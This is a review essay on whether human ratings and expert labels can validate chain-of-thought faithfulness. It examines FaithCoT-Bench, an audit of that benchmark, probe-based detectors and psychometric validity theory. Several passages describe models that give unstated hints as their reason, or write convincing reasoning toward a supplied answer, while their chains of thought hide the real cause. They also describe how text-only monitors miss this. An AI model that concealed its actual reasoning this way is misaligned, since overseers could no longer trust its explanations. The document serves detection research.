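Two reliable groups of raters can lead to opposite conclusions about the same language-model judge. Narayanan used SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had written of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article, which is faithfulness to a source text rather than explanation faithfulness. Narayanan had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate the same summaries. Averaged over the four qualities, its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings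 and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A researcher would probably call the model a promising judge if they had only the experts' ratings, but useless if they had only the crowdworkers'.

The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since one crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. For coherence, the average ratings had a reliability of 0.79 for the expert panel and 0.83 for the crowd panel. Correcting for this noise raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64, but its correlation with the crowd only from 0.030 to 0.033.

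A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowd either. Across six versions of the judge model, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

Narayanan found that the system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The article accounted for more of the variation in the crowd's ratings, at 11% to 16%. The crowdworkers seem to have responded consistently to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, which makes their ratings nearly useless for comparing systems, however reliable they are.

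The study covers one dataset, one family of judges and one set of instructions to the judge, and it does not show that the experts were right. The panels also worked differently. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, then rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that increase may have come from experts correcting mistakes, and some only from experts moving toward their colleagues' scores. Narayanan does not identify why the two panels diverged.

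Anyone who validates a faithfulness judge should report who the human raters were, what they saw and whether they worked independently. If two panels disagree about how a model added 36 and 59, a third panel would add another opinion about the text, but only evidence from the model could show which panel was right.

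## A benchmark labelled by experts, examined for validity

Researchers sometimes adopt a panel's labels as a standard before anyone has checked them against a model. *FaithCoT-Bench*, the clearest case, contains more than 1,000 chains of thought. Two experts in language-model reasoning, who saw only text, labelled each chain faithful or unfaithful, and a detector of unfaithful reasoning scores well on the benchmark by reproducing their labels.

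The chains of thought answer 378 questions, 100 each on logic, common misconceptions and algebra, and 78 on biology. They come from four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Earlier studies had mostly shown that chains of thought can be unfaithful in general. The benchmark's designers wanted to know whether a particular chain is unfaithful, because users need to know that.

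### Visible signs in place of a hidden process

The benchmark defines a chain as faithful if it reflects the model's internal reasoning. Its designers accept that nobody can observe that reasoning directly. They argue that unfaithfulness often leaves traces in the text, and they use those traces as "practical substitutes" for the missing ground truth.

This hypothesis is reasonable, since METR's experiment with clues showed that text can reveal a hidden cause. But METR knew which models had received a clue, so it could count the reader's mistakes. *FaithCoT-Bench* has no such record, and its labels cannot test the hypothesis they depend on. The paper leaves that test to future work with tools that look inside the model.

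The same substitution appears in the annotators' instructions. Annotators judge whether a chain reflects the model's internal reasoning, which the instructions define as being consistent, transparent and causally aligned with how the model reached the answer. An annotator can check consistency by reading the chain, but not how the model reached the answer. The instructions also state that annotators are not judging whether the answer is correct, and that a chain with factual or logical errors can still be faithful.

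Unfaithful chains fall into two categories. In post-hoc reasoning, the model reaches an answer first and then writes steps to justify it. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. Each category has four signs. The last column of this table gives a way a faithful chain could show each sign.

| Sign | What annotators look for | How a faithful chain could show it |
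|---|---|---|
| *Post-hoc reasoning* | | |
| Selective explanation | Detailed support for the chosen answer and little about the others | The model considered only one option seriously |
| Poor analysis of other options | Incomplete or perfunctory reasons for rejecting them | The model barely evaluated them |
| Revision of earlier conclusions | Earlier steps altered or contradicted to fit the answer | The model changed its mind as it wrote |
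| Unsupported confidence | A confident answer with little evidence | The model was overconfident |
| *Spurious reasoning chains* | | |
| Step skipping | A jump to the conclusion without essential steps | The model did not compute those steps |
| Unjustified reversal | A claim overturned without a reason | The model switched for no good reason |
| Weak or irrelevant justification | Steps loosely related to the options | The model relied on irrelevant facts |
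| Invalid reasoning | Mostly incoherent or irrelevant steps | The model reasoned badly |

The last two signs and unsupported confidence mainly describe bad reasoning. Step skipping and unexplained reversals are better evidence of hidden reasoning, especially when the answer is right, because something outside the text may have produced the answer. Selective explanation could be a sign of either bad or hidden reasoning. Step skipping accounts for about a quarter of the signs that annotators recorded, and selective explanation for about a fifth.

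The signs can also miss unfaithfulness. An explanation that describes solving 36 + 59 by carrying would show none of the eight signs. Raters might instead mark an honest explanation, one that describes estimating the sum and finding the last digit, as skipping steps.

Two of the published examples show how hard the signs are to apply. In one, a model's reasoning chain addresses whether "coma" originally stood for a phrase. The chain traces the word to the Greek for deep sleep, concludes that it never stood for a phrase, and ends with the right option. The annotators labelled the chain unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but it is difficult to find a step that overturns an earlier one.

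In the other, a model summarises a passage about public ceremonies for ancestors. It writes that the core issue is the need for better regulation, then chooses the wrong option, one about promoting traditional culture. The annotators objected to the unexplained leap from one to the other. An unstated influence may have caused it, but a model that weighed the options badly could have written the same text.

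Some evidence suggests that the labels are about more than errors. *FaithCoT-Bench* compares two language-model judges, one that looks for mistakes in individual steps and one that judges the faithfulness of the whole chain. Measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, the faithfulness judge matched the labels better in 14 of 16 combinations of model and subject. The annotators therefore seem to have at least partly followed the instruction not to equate errors with unfaithfulness. But both judges read only the text, so this comparison cannot show whether the part of the labels that isn't about errors is about the mechanism.

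### A kappa reached after discussion

The annotators worked in three rounds. They first labelled every chain independently, recording their confidence and, for each chain they labelled unfaithful, the reason and the steps responsible. They then discussed the chains on which they disagreed or had low confidence, and refined the two categories into the eight signs using patterns they had noticed. Finally, they checked each other's labels against the refined list, discussed the remaining disagreements, and discarded the chains they could not agree on.

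The final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97 across the four subjects, which *FaithCoT-Bench* presents as evidence that the labels are reliable and trustworthy. Much of such a figure can come from the procedure of discussing disagreements and discarding those that remain. If two annotators each call half of 100 chains unfaithful and agree on 70 of them, their kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. They then discuss the other 30 and settle 20, which raises kappa to 0.8 if each still calls half the chains unfaithful. Discarding the ten they cannot settle raises kappa to 1, although nobody has learned anything new about the models.

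A high kappa after discussion shows that two people could agree on how to read the guidelines and apply them to these chains, but not that two other experts would reach the same labels. The first-round kappa would be better evidence of that, and a new pair of annotators would be better still. The third round is not an independent check on the signs, because the annotators had derived them from the same chains. As with any text-only panel, no kappa can show that the labels match what happened inside the models.

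Discarding chains on which the annotators could not agree also makes the benchmark easier than real use. Four models answering 378 questions could have produced 1,512 chains, but the published analysis includes 1,183. Presumably, some of the missing 329 were invalid outputs and others were disputed. Users will encounter disputed chains, and a detector's benchmark score is little evidence of how it would handle them.

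### Wrong answers and unfaithful labels

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, an audit of the benchmark by Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, found that the labels are closely tied to whether the answer is right. The audit used the publicly released data, whose counts differ from those in the published analysis.

| | Labelled unfaithful, published analysis | Labelled unfaithful, public release |
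|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 204 of 393 (52%) | 233 of 514 (45%) |
| Right answers | 185 of 790 (23%) | 107 of 789 (14%) |

Wrong answers are more than twice as likely as right ones to be labelled unfaithful in the first set of counts, and more than three times as likely in the second. The share of unfaithful chains that have wrong answers also differs between versions, at 52% in the published analysis and 69% in the release.

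The difference between versions casts doubt on the reliability of the labels. The number of right answers hardly changed, but the number labelled unfaithful fell from 185 to 107. If both versions contain mostly the same right answers, about one label in ten changed, despite a kappa above 0.8. The earlier labels are no longer public, so the auditors could not check which ones changed or repeat their analysis on them.

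The release's documentation also swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. The auditors found the correct meaning by comparing the codes with the stored answers, and the maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026. The labels were unaffected, but anyone who relied on the documentation would have attributed results for right answers to wrong ones.

The auditors measured how well a predictor matches the labels using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful chain gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. A perfect predictor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the predictor tends to score faithful chains higher than unfaithful ones.

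In the release, 69% of unfaithful chains have wrong answers and 71% of faithful chains have right ones. A predictor of unfaithfulness that uses only whether the answer is wrong therefore has an AUROC of about 0.70, the average of the two rates. The same calculation on the published counts gives 0.64, so the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness is weaker there but still present.

The auditors compared this predictor with several automatic metrics and with GPT-4o mini as a judge. They gave the judge the question, the options and the chain, but not the correct answer.

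| Predictor of the unfaithful label | All chains | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | | |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Step-removal metric, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |

The judge's figures cover all 1,303 fully labelled chains. The other figures cover the 633 chains for which every metric was available, all from Llama and Qwen. On those 633, the judge scored 0.771 overall.

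No automatic metric was better at identifying unfaithful chains than checking whether the answer was wrong, even after the auditors reversed the metrics that ranked chains backwards. Among chains with wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than guessing. A developer who used such a metric to find unfaithful chains might mostly find wrong answers, and would have no evidence that the metric could distinguish an honest mistake from an unfaithful one.

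The judge did better. It predicted the labels even within the separate columns for right and wrong answers, which shows that the labels reflect more than whether the answer was correct. However, its instructions listed much the same signs as the annotators' guidelines, such as steps that do not support the answer, and that overlap could explain some of its agreement with the experts.

Among chains with right answers, longer ones were also somewhat more likely to be labelled unfaithful. One metric, which counted the steps that did not follow from the question and earlier steps, seemed to work on these chains, but its performance fell to about chance when the auditors divided the count by the number of steps.

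### Why wrongness might go with the label

The annotators may have penalised wrong answers. Their instructions told them not to, but an expert who spots a mistake may read the whole chain more suspiciously, and the auditors think it plausible that the annotators could see whether each answer was correct. Even impartial annotators could have produced the same result, because the definition of unfaithfulness they applied includes irrelevant steps and skipped steps. These often lead to wrong answers, so the definition will pick out wrong answers more often.

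It is also possible that models really are less faithful when they are wrong. A model that does not know the answer to a biology question may guess and then write a plausible justification. *FaithCoT-Bench* favours this explanation for questions that depend on knowledge. It counts 79 chains about common misconceptions that were both wrong and unfaithful, and 73 logic chains that were wrong but faithful. Du and colleagues also find that models often seem to invent a wrong answer at the end, which supports the same explanation.

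These accounts concern the link between wrongness and the label. The result for the step-removal metric needs a separate explanation. The metric deletes each step in turn, records how far the probability of the model's answer changes, and averages the changes:

score = (1/T) Σ |P(answer | whole chain) − P(answer | chain without step i)|,

where T is the number of steps. A higher score should mean a more faithful chain, because the answer depends on more of the steps. But right answers labelled faithful had the lowest average score, 0.230, while the other three groups averaged between 0.371 and 0.405.

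The auditors suggest that a model which can solve a problem by itself will recover its answer when a step is missing, so its chain gets a low score. A model that could not have reached the answer by itself depends more on what it has written, so its chain gets a high score. On this account, the metric measures how much the answer depends on the text and fails as a measure of faithfulness.

The labels may be at fault as well as the metric. For example, a model might answer 95 to 36 + 59 whichever line of its working is deleted. An annotator who sees tidy working will probably call it faithful. But if faithfulness is defined by the effect of removing steps, a low score is correct, because the deletions don't change the answer. A reversed result is then evidence that the labels and the metric measure different things, but it doesn't show which is closer to the model's mechanism.

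### A replication with hints

The auditors created their own unfaithful cases so that the comparison would not depend on the annotators. They gave Llama and Qwen maths problems, and when a model got one wrong, they asked again with a hint such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", where B was correct. They kept a chain if the model switched to the right answer without mentioning the hint. This produced 185 chains for Llama and 70 for Qwen. They compared these with chains from problems the models had solved without help.

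In one case, Llama answered E without a hint. When given a hint towards B, it wrote a derivation of B that looked sound, and nothing in the text would have alerted an annotator to the hint's influence.

Every chain in the replication ended in a right answer and nobody labelled the chains by reading them, yet the step-removal metric still performed below chance. On the multiple-choice problems, where the auditors could calculate it, its AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. With a differently worded hint, the figures were 0.390 and 0.270. The metric also performed below chance among right answers in the benchmark. A tendency to penalise wrong answers cannot explain either result.

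The replication is weaker evidence about what the metric ought to measure. The auditors acknowledge that the comparison chains came from problems the models could already solve, so their answers were bound to change less often after deletions. The hint may also have mattered less than the labels imply. When the auditors reran Llama without the hint, it solved 59% of the problems it had previously got wrong, so some of the switches probably had nothing to do with the hint.

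It is also unclear whether these chains were unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out the hint does not by itself prove unfaithfulness. A hint could lead a model to try a calculation that it then uses. The chain would omit part of the cause but correctly describe the rest, and a high score on the step-removal metric would be correct.

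These results don't show whether annotators penalise wrong answers, because the replication contains none. A direct test would show annotators the same chains with and without the correct answer and check whether the labels change. Until someone runs that test, the gap between 45% and 14% cannot be read as a difference in how faithfully models reason.

### Comparing constructed cases with labelled ones

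The auditors also tested whether the labelled chains resemble chains of known origin. They trained probes on a model's internal activity to separate constructed unfaithful chains from genuine ones, then applied the same probes to the benchmark. If the two kinds of unfaithfulness are alike inside the model, these probes should do better than chance on the benchmark.

Besides the hint-induced chains, they used instructed chains, made by giving a model the correct answer and telling it to write convincing reasoning that led there. Probes could distinguish these from genuine solutions in all seven models tested, but this ability did not carry over to the benchmark. The table gives the average AUROC across the model's layers.

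| Probe trained on | Labelled wrong answers | Labelled right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed chains, Llama | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Hint-induced chains, Llama | 0.616 | 0.555 |
| Hint-induced chains, Qwen | 0.484 | 0.425 |

Only the 0.616 result differed significantly from chance in the expected direction. In a further exploratory test, hint-induced chains from logic problems transferred to labelled wrong answers in Qwen (0.553) but not in Llama.

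These results suggest that detectors trained on instructed unfaithfulness could learn to recognise the effects of the instruction and miss the kind of chain that experts call unfaithful. Researchers might train detectors on instructed unfaithfulness because it is easy to produce.

The partial success with hints is the best evidence that the labels reflect something about the models. A probe trained on the question alone did not transfer, so question difficulty is an unlikely explanation. A classifier trained on the text did not transfer either. Oddly, the hint-induced chains all end in right answers but resembled unfaithful chains with wrong answers, not those with right ones. The auditors do not know what these two kinds of chain have in common. One possibility is uncertainty that arises while the model writes, which a probe on the question would miss.

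The auditors also trained probes directly on the labels. The probes could predict the labels for Llama's wrong answers, with an AUROC of about 0.67, and for Qwen's right answers, with an AUROC of about 0.70. In both models, probes trained on right answers did not work on wrong answers, or vice versa. The samples were small, with only 26 unfaithful right answers for Llama, but "unfaithful" may mean something different for right answers than for wrong ones, in which case a single score for the whole benchmark would mix two properties.

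The auditors recorded the activity for these probes while the models processed the finished chains again, so it represents the text the models had just read. The experts also used only the text. A probe may therefore predict their labels from features of the writing, without detecting anything about how the model originally produced the answer. In Llama, adding a probe to the GPT-4o mini judge improved predictions for wrong answers, which shows that the activity held information the judge had missed, but that information could still be about the text.

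### Labels as the standard for detectors

The problem becomes circular when researchers use the labels to validate methods that examine a model's internals. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector intended to go beyond judging the text. Several of the benchmark's designers worked on the paper. The detector traces which internal features contributed to selected words in each sentence and builds a graph from the results. It builds another graph from the model's representations of the written sentences, and treats a large distance between the two graphs as a sign of unfaithfulness.

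The distance is partly learned, because training adjusts the detector so that the distance is small for chains the experts labelled faithful and large for chains they labelled unfaithful. The experts' labels therefore determine what counts as a mismatch between the text and the computation, and the benchmark then scores the detector against other labels from the same experts. If the detector used internal evidence to disagree with the experts and was correct, the benchmark would still count that as an error.

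The detector's accuracy for Llama ranged from 69% to 78% across the four subjects. Shen and colleagues also found that each category of unfaithfulness was associated with a different part of the distance. Post-hoc reasoning correlated with differences between individual sentences (0.58), and spurious chains correlated with differences in how sentences were connected (0.61). Training used only the faithful and unfaithful labels, so it did not directly impose this pattern. But the experts had assigned the categories by reading, and contradictions or missing steps could affect both graphs.

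A judge that reads only the text may even do better against such labels. On the logic questions, *FaithCoT-Bench* reports 73.6% accuracy and an F1 of 77.7 for its faithfulness judge on Llama's chains, while the detector that uses Llama's internals reached 69.0% accuracy and an F1 of 60.8. Shen and colleagues did not include that judge in their comparison, and the two papers may have used different versions of the labels or different test chains. Even a fair comparison on these labels would only show which method better predicts what two experts thought of the text.

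Replacing the labels with an automatic metric would create the same problem. The auditors found a signal that correlated at 0.87 with the step-removal metric but predicted the experts' labels no better than chance. A researcher would have judged that signal an excellent detector or a useless one depending on which standard they used. Neither standard has yet passed a test against chains whose mechanism is known.

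## Psychometric validity frameworks applied to faithfulness ratings

Psychologists in the 1950s had tests for properties such as anxiety but no accepted standard for checking the scores, and expert opinion was often no better than the tests. *FaithCoT-Bench* has a very similar problem. Psychologists have since developed several accounts of what makes a score valid, and five of them apply to faithfulness ratings.

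One example is enough to compare the frameworks. A panel reads a model's claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. The panelists see only the text and rate it 4.6 out of 5 on average, and the researchers want to report this number as the explanation's faithfulness.

### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote about properties for which no single criterion is fully adequate. They proposed stating how such a property relates to other things, then checking whether the scores fit those relations. They called this system of relations a nomological network, meaning a web of laws.

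In their main example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But if scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and are unrelated to social class and career goals, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

For faithfulness ratings, the main rival explanation is plausibility, so a useful network needs relations on which the two differ. These five would do:

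1. Ratings fall when researchers change the mechanism so that the explanation is no longer true, even if the text stays the same.
2. Ratings stay the same when an editor improves the wording without changing what the explanation claims.
3. Ratings stay the same when raters learn that the model's answer is wrong.
4. Among equally plausible explanations, those with higher ratings agree better with the results of interventions on the model.
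5. Among explanations that readers can follow, those with higher ratings help them more in predicting the model's answers to altered questions.

The panel's 4.6 is certain to fail the first test, because raters who see only the text cannot notice the change. The evidence on the last two tests is thin. Tutek and colleagues found only a weak correlation between raters' judgments of support and the effect of unlearning steps. Hase and Bansal's results on prediction were inconclusive.

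A prediction can fail even when the ratings are valid. Cronbach and Meehl note that when two measures that should correlate do not, the fault could lie in either measure or in the idea of the construct. If ratings do not match the results of deleting steps, for example, deletion may be a poor measure of faithfulness. A failure of the first prediction would have fewer other explanations, since the researchers made the change themselves.

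The ratings a researcher should expect depend on how faithfulness is defined. Anyone who thinks an explanation only has to match a model's behaviour would expect ratings not to fall when a program that carries is replaced by one that estimates but produces the same outputs. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar dispute between someone who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and someone who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test is valid can convince the other that it is not. Researchers who publish faithfulness ratings therefore also need to publish the predictions they expect the ratings to satisfy.

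Cronbach and Meehl also warn against treating expert opinion as a criterion by default. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A test that checks whether patients count the dots in a figure may sample rigidity just as well. Similarly, the experts who labelled *FaithCoT-Bench* looked for signs such as skipped steps, and a detector that uses other signs is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with them.

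Expert opinion can still be a starting point. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted thermometers partly because the readings roughly agreed with it. The readings then turned out to be more consistent than touch and to fit simpler laws, so people stopped checking them by touch. A detector trained on experts' labels could replace the experts in the same way if its scores followed experimental changes to models more closely than the labels did, which agreement with the labels alone can't show.

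### Two properties measured in two ways

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observe that every score reflects both the property being measured and the method used to measure it. A 1-to-5 rating of an explanation depends partly on the explanation and partly on how people fill in rating forms. To separate the two, researchers need to measure at least two properties by at least two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of all the resulting correlations.

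The numbers in the following matrix are invented. People rate 200 highlight explanations for faithfulness and plausibility. The second measure of faithfulness is how far the model's confidence drops when the researcher deletes the highlighted words. The second measure of plausibility is how much each highlight overlaps with the words other people marked. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

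| | Rated faithfulness | Rated plausibility | Faithfulness by intervention | Plausibility by overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated faithfulness | (0.85) | | | |
| Rated plausibility | 0.78 | (0.85) | | |
| Faithfulness by intervention | 0.15 | 0.14 | (0.80) | |
| Plausibility by overlap | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.10 | (0.90) |

In the first column, rated faithfulness correlates at 0.78 with rated plausibility but at only 0.15 with faithfulness measured by intervention, which is the pattern expected when ratings lack construct validity. In the second column, plausibility ratings correlate with the intervention measure almost as strongly (0.14), so asking raters about faithfulness added almost no information about it.

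Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading such a matrix. The first is that two measures of the same property should correlate substantially. The two faithfulness measures correlate at 0.15, which is just distinguishable from zero with 200 explanations but too low to be encouraging. The two plausibility measures correlate at a respectable 0.60.

Under the second criterion, that correlation should also exceed those between measures that share neither property nor method. Plausibility meets this criterion, but faithfulness does not, because its ratings correlate at 0.55 with the overlap measure of plausibility.

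The third criterion compares the same correlation with the correlations between different properties measured by the same method. Both properties fail here, since 0.15 and 0.60 are below 0.78. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were probably typical of research on individual differences, so failing only this criterion would be weak evidence against faithfulness ratings in particular.

Fourth, the properties should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used. Checking this requires a third property, such as clarity, because two properties have only one relationship between them and a pattern needs more than one.

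If the ratings worked, rated faithfulness might instead correlate at 0.65 with the intervention and 0.30 with rated plausibility.

The matrix also helps rule out two other explanations for the failure. Noise does not explain the low correlation of 0.15, because correcting for the unreliability of both measures raises it only to 0.15 / √(0.85 × 0.80) = 0.18. Faithfulness and plausibility are also nearly unrelated in this collection, since the two measures that do not use ratings correlate at 0.10. However, raters may have judged whether the highlighted words were sufficient for the verdict, while the researcher tested what happened without them. A rating form that states the claim being tested would remove this ambiguity.

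Because faithfulness and plausibility are nearly unrelated here, a calculation from Cronbach and Meehl can roughly estimate the irrelevant variation in the ratings. If a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, the correlation of 0.55 implies that roughly 30% or more of the variation in the faithfulness ratings is unrelated to faithfulness.

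The example departs from Campbell and Fiske's design because deleting words and counting overlaps are different procedures, so the matrix cannot show how much of either score comes from its method. The matrix can still show that the ratings fail as a measure of faithfulness.

Real matrices can look much like this one. Campbell and Fiske reproduce data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. The ratings were reliable (0.74 to 0.89), but ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, as if children mostly recorded whether they thought well of a classmate. Ratings correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with scores for the same trait on a word-association test. The association test was unreliable (0.28 to 0.42), which may have made the ratings look somewhat less valid than they were. An unreliable intervention would do the same to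 faithfulness ratings.

### Scales that did not separate

Studies of explanations seldom check whether their scales measure different things. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* and reported a result unfavorable to their own scales. Each of their 166 participants saw six product reviews, each with two explanations of why an AI system had classified it as real or fake. ChatGPT wrote one explanation, and the other highlighted words in the review. Participants compared the two explanations on 13 statements grouped into six scales: understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load.

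Each scale was reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently people answer the statements within a scale) between 0.71 and 0.88, above the usual threshold of 0.70. But after allowing for noise, five of the six scales correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.99. The sixth, cognitive load, correlated with the others at only 0.21 to 0.35.

Naveed and colleagues applied a common test, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, which requires a scale to have more in common with its own statements than with any other scale. To pass, satisfaction and understandability could correlate at no more than 0.84, but they correlated at 0.99. They attributed the overlap to a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every answer. They kept the six scales because earlier research treats them as distinct, but described differences between them as provisional.

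The overlap could have other causes. Participants always compared the same two formats, so anyone who strongly preferred written explanations would tend to favour them on every scale. Ratings of single explanations might separate the properties better. Cognitive load was also the only scale on which agreement counted against an explanation, so its independence could partly be due to the wording. Because every scale used the same method, the correlations alone cannot show whether the properties were alike or the questionnaire made them look alike.

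The study did not measure faithfulness, but one item in its understandability scale came close. Participants judged which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average understandability rating was 1.31 in favour of the written explanations. Naveed and colleagues had designed those explanations around the cues that people use to spot fake reviews, such as repeated praise, and had not tried to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. Participants' sense of transparency was therefore not evidence of how the classifier worked. A faithfulness scale added to this questionnaire could easily reach an alpha of 0.85 and still measure how much people liked the explanation.

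### What a rating lets in and leaves out

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), restates his 1989 view that validity is an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation and use of a score. He names two main threats to validity.

Construct-irrelevant variance is consistent variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Messick divides it into irrelevant difficulty, as when a history test is too hard for a poor reader who knows the history, and irrelevant easiness, as when a question gives away its own answer. Both can affect ratings of explanations. If a model adds two numbers by estimating the total and finding the last digit, an honest account of this is rated lower because it sounds muddled, while a false claim that the model carried digits is rated higher because carrying is familiar. Because this variation is consistent,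 raters can agree closely on the scores it distorts.

Construct underrepresentation means that a measurement omits part of the construct. For example, a rating form may cover whether the stated reasons are true but not whether the explanation left out other reasons. An explanation of a bail decision that cites past convictions might score well on such a form even if the defendant's neighbourhood mattered more. Raters who see only text cannot compare the explanation with the model, so their ratings omit most of what faithfulness means.

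Whether a source of variation is irrelevant depends on the construct. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas could be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of a broader construct called mathematical power. Similarly, clarity belongs in a score for an explanation's overall quality but not in a score for its faithfulness.

Messick distinguishes six aspects of validity. Applied to the average of 4.6, they lead to different questions.

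| Aspect | Question about the 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Content | Does the form cover everything faithfulness involves, including omitted causes? |
| Substantive | Did raters compare the explanation with evidence about the model, or just check the arithmetic? |
| Structural | Does averaging make sense for this property? |
| Generalisability | Would other raters, models and tasks give similar results? |
| External | Do ratings follow interventions more closely than they follow plausibility? |
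| Consequential | If acting on the score harms someone, is a fault in the measurement responsible? |

High agreement between raters helps answer only part of the generalisability question. Answering the substantive question requires evidence about what raters do, and Messick suggests asking people to think aloud or recording their eye movements. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that thinking aloud can change people's judgments, so recording eye movements may be safer. It can show, for example, that a rater never looked at the intervention results on the screen and so can't have used them.

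The last question is narrower than it seems, since Messick does not regard a score as invalid just because its use has bad effects. If accurate ratings show that a hospital's diagnostic model gives unfaithful explanations, and doctors stop using it, that may be a loss, but it doesn't make the ratings invalid. The bad effect does count against their validity if the hospital buys a worse model because raters mistook its fluent explanations for faithful ones.

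### From a score to a decision

Kane treats validation as an argument whose weakest step needs the most attention. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise his 2013 version as a chain of four inferences. For the 4.6, the chain would run as follows:

1. **Scoring:** from the raters' responses to the score of 4.6. This assumes that they understood the form and that nobody made an error in recording or averaging.
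2. **Generalisation:** from this panel's score to the score that similar panels would give. Close agreement between raters supports this step.
3. **Extrapolation:** from what such panels would say to how accurately the explanation describes the model.
4. **Decision:** from that accuracy to an action, such as telling users that they can rely on the model's explanations.

The argument fails at the third link, extrapolation. Hiring a hundred more raters would strengthen only the second link, generalisation, which may already be sound. The argument for *FaithCoT-Bench* has the same gap. Its high kappa supports generalisation, but extrapolation depends on the untested assumption that unfaithfulness leaves visible traces.

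The argument could also fail earlier, at the initial scoring step, depending on what the score is supposed to mean. If 4.6 means "readers find this faithful", the scoring step is sound. But if raters were told to compare the explanation with the mechanism, the step fails because they could not have followed that instruction.

The same 4.6 rating can be used in a different argument in which every step holds. A company that wants to know which explanations its customers will accept needs to extrapolate from raters to customers, an inference that is much easier to defend and test.

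An argument can also seem complete because nobody thought to include an assumption. Messick makes this criticism of Kane's 1992 example, a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. Kane listed seven assumptions that needed evidence, but did not consider whether strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others, as it does in a total score. Averaging ratings across an explanation's sentences has the same problem, because nine accurate sentences about minor details could outweigh one false sentence about what decided the answer.

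### Whether faithfulness causes the rating

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reduce validity to two conditions. A test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want researchers to study how the property affects the scores rather than how it correlates with other properties.

Faithfulness is a relation between a text and a mechanism, so it exists if the text makes a definite claim about the mechanism. "The model carried a 1" is such a claim, but "the model considered the question carefully" may be too vague.

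The second condition is harder. The mechanism can affect text-only raters' judgements only through what the model writes. This is not a fault in itself, since a thermometer responds to the temperature of a room only through its mercury. In METR's experiment, using a clue left signs in the chain of thought that a reader could notice, so the mechanism did affect the judgement through the text.

A cue that raters respond to may accompany unfaithfulness without being an effect of it. For example, hard questions might make models both write hesitantly and give unfaithful explanations. Raters who penalise hesitation would then give unfaithful explanations lower scores, even though unfaithfulness had no influence on the scores. Researchers could test for this by changing the mechanism while keeping the question the same, and checking whether the hesitation changes.

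Second, raters may respond to the mechanism but not to whether the explanation matches it. Someone who penalises every sign of a clue would also penalise an explanation that discloses using one, so their ratings would measure the use of clues rather than faithfulness.

The model swap can separate these effects. With one program that carries, one that estimates and an explanation of each method, there are four pairs of program and text, and two of them match. The effect of faithfulness is the average rating of the matching pairs minus the average rating of the others. If raters give the carrying text a 5 and the estimating text a 2 whichever program produced the answer, the effect is

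(5 + 2)/2 − (5 + 2)/2 = 0.

That result does not prove that faithfulness never affects ratings, because the mechanism can influence raters only through the texts, and the researcher held those fixed. In ordinary use, a program that estimates might write something different from one that carries, and raters might notice.

Influence through visible cues is therefore enough for validity in this sense only when a model's writing changes with its mechanism in a way that reveals a mismatch between the explanation and the mechanism. It is not enough for a model that describes the school method of addition no matter how it computed the sum.

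The two conditions also set no minimum strength for the effect. Ratings based on a cue that faithfulness causes could satisfy both conditions even if the cue were so weak that the ratings were nearly useless for judging a single explanation.

### One set of ratings, several verdicts

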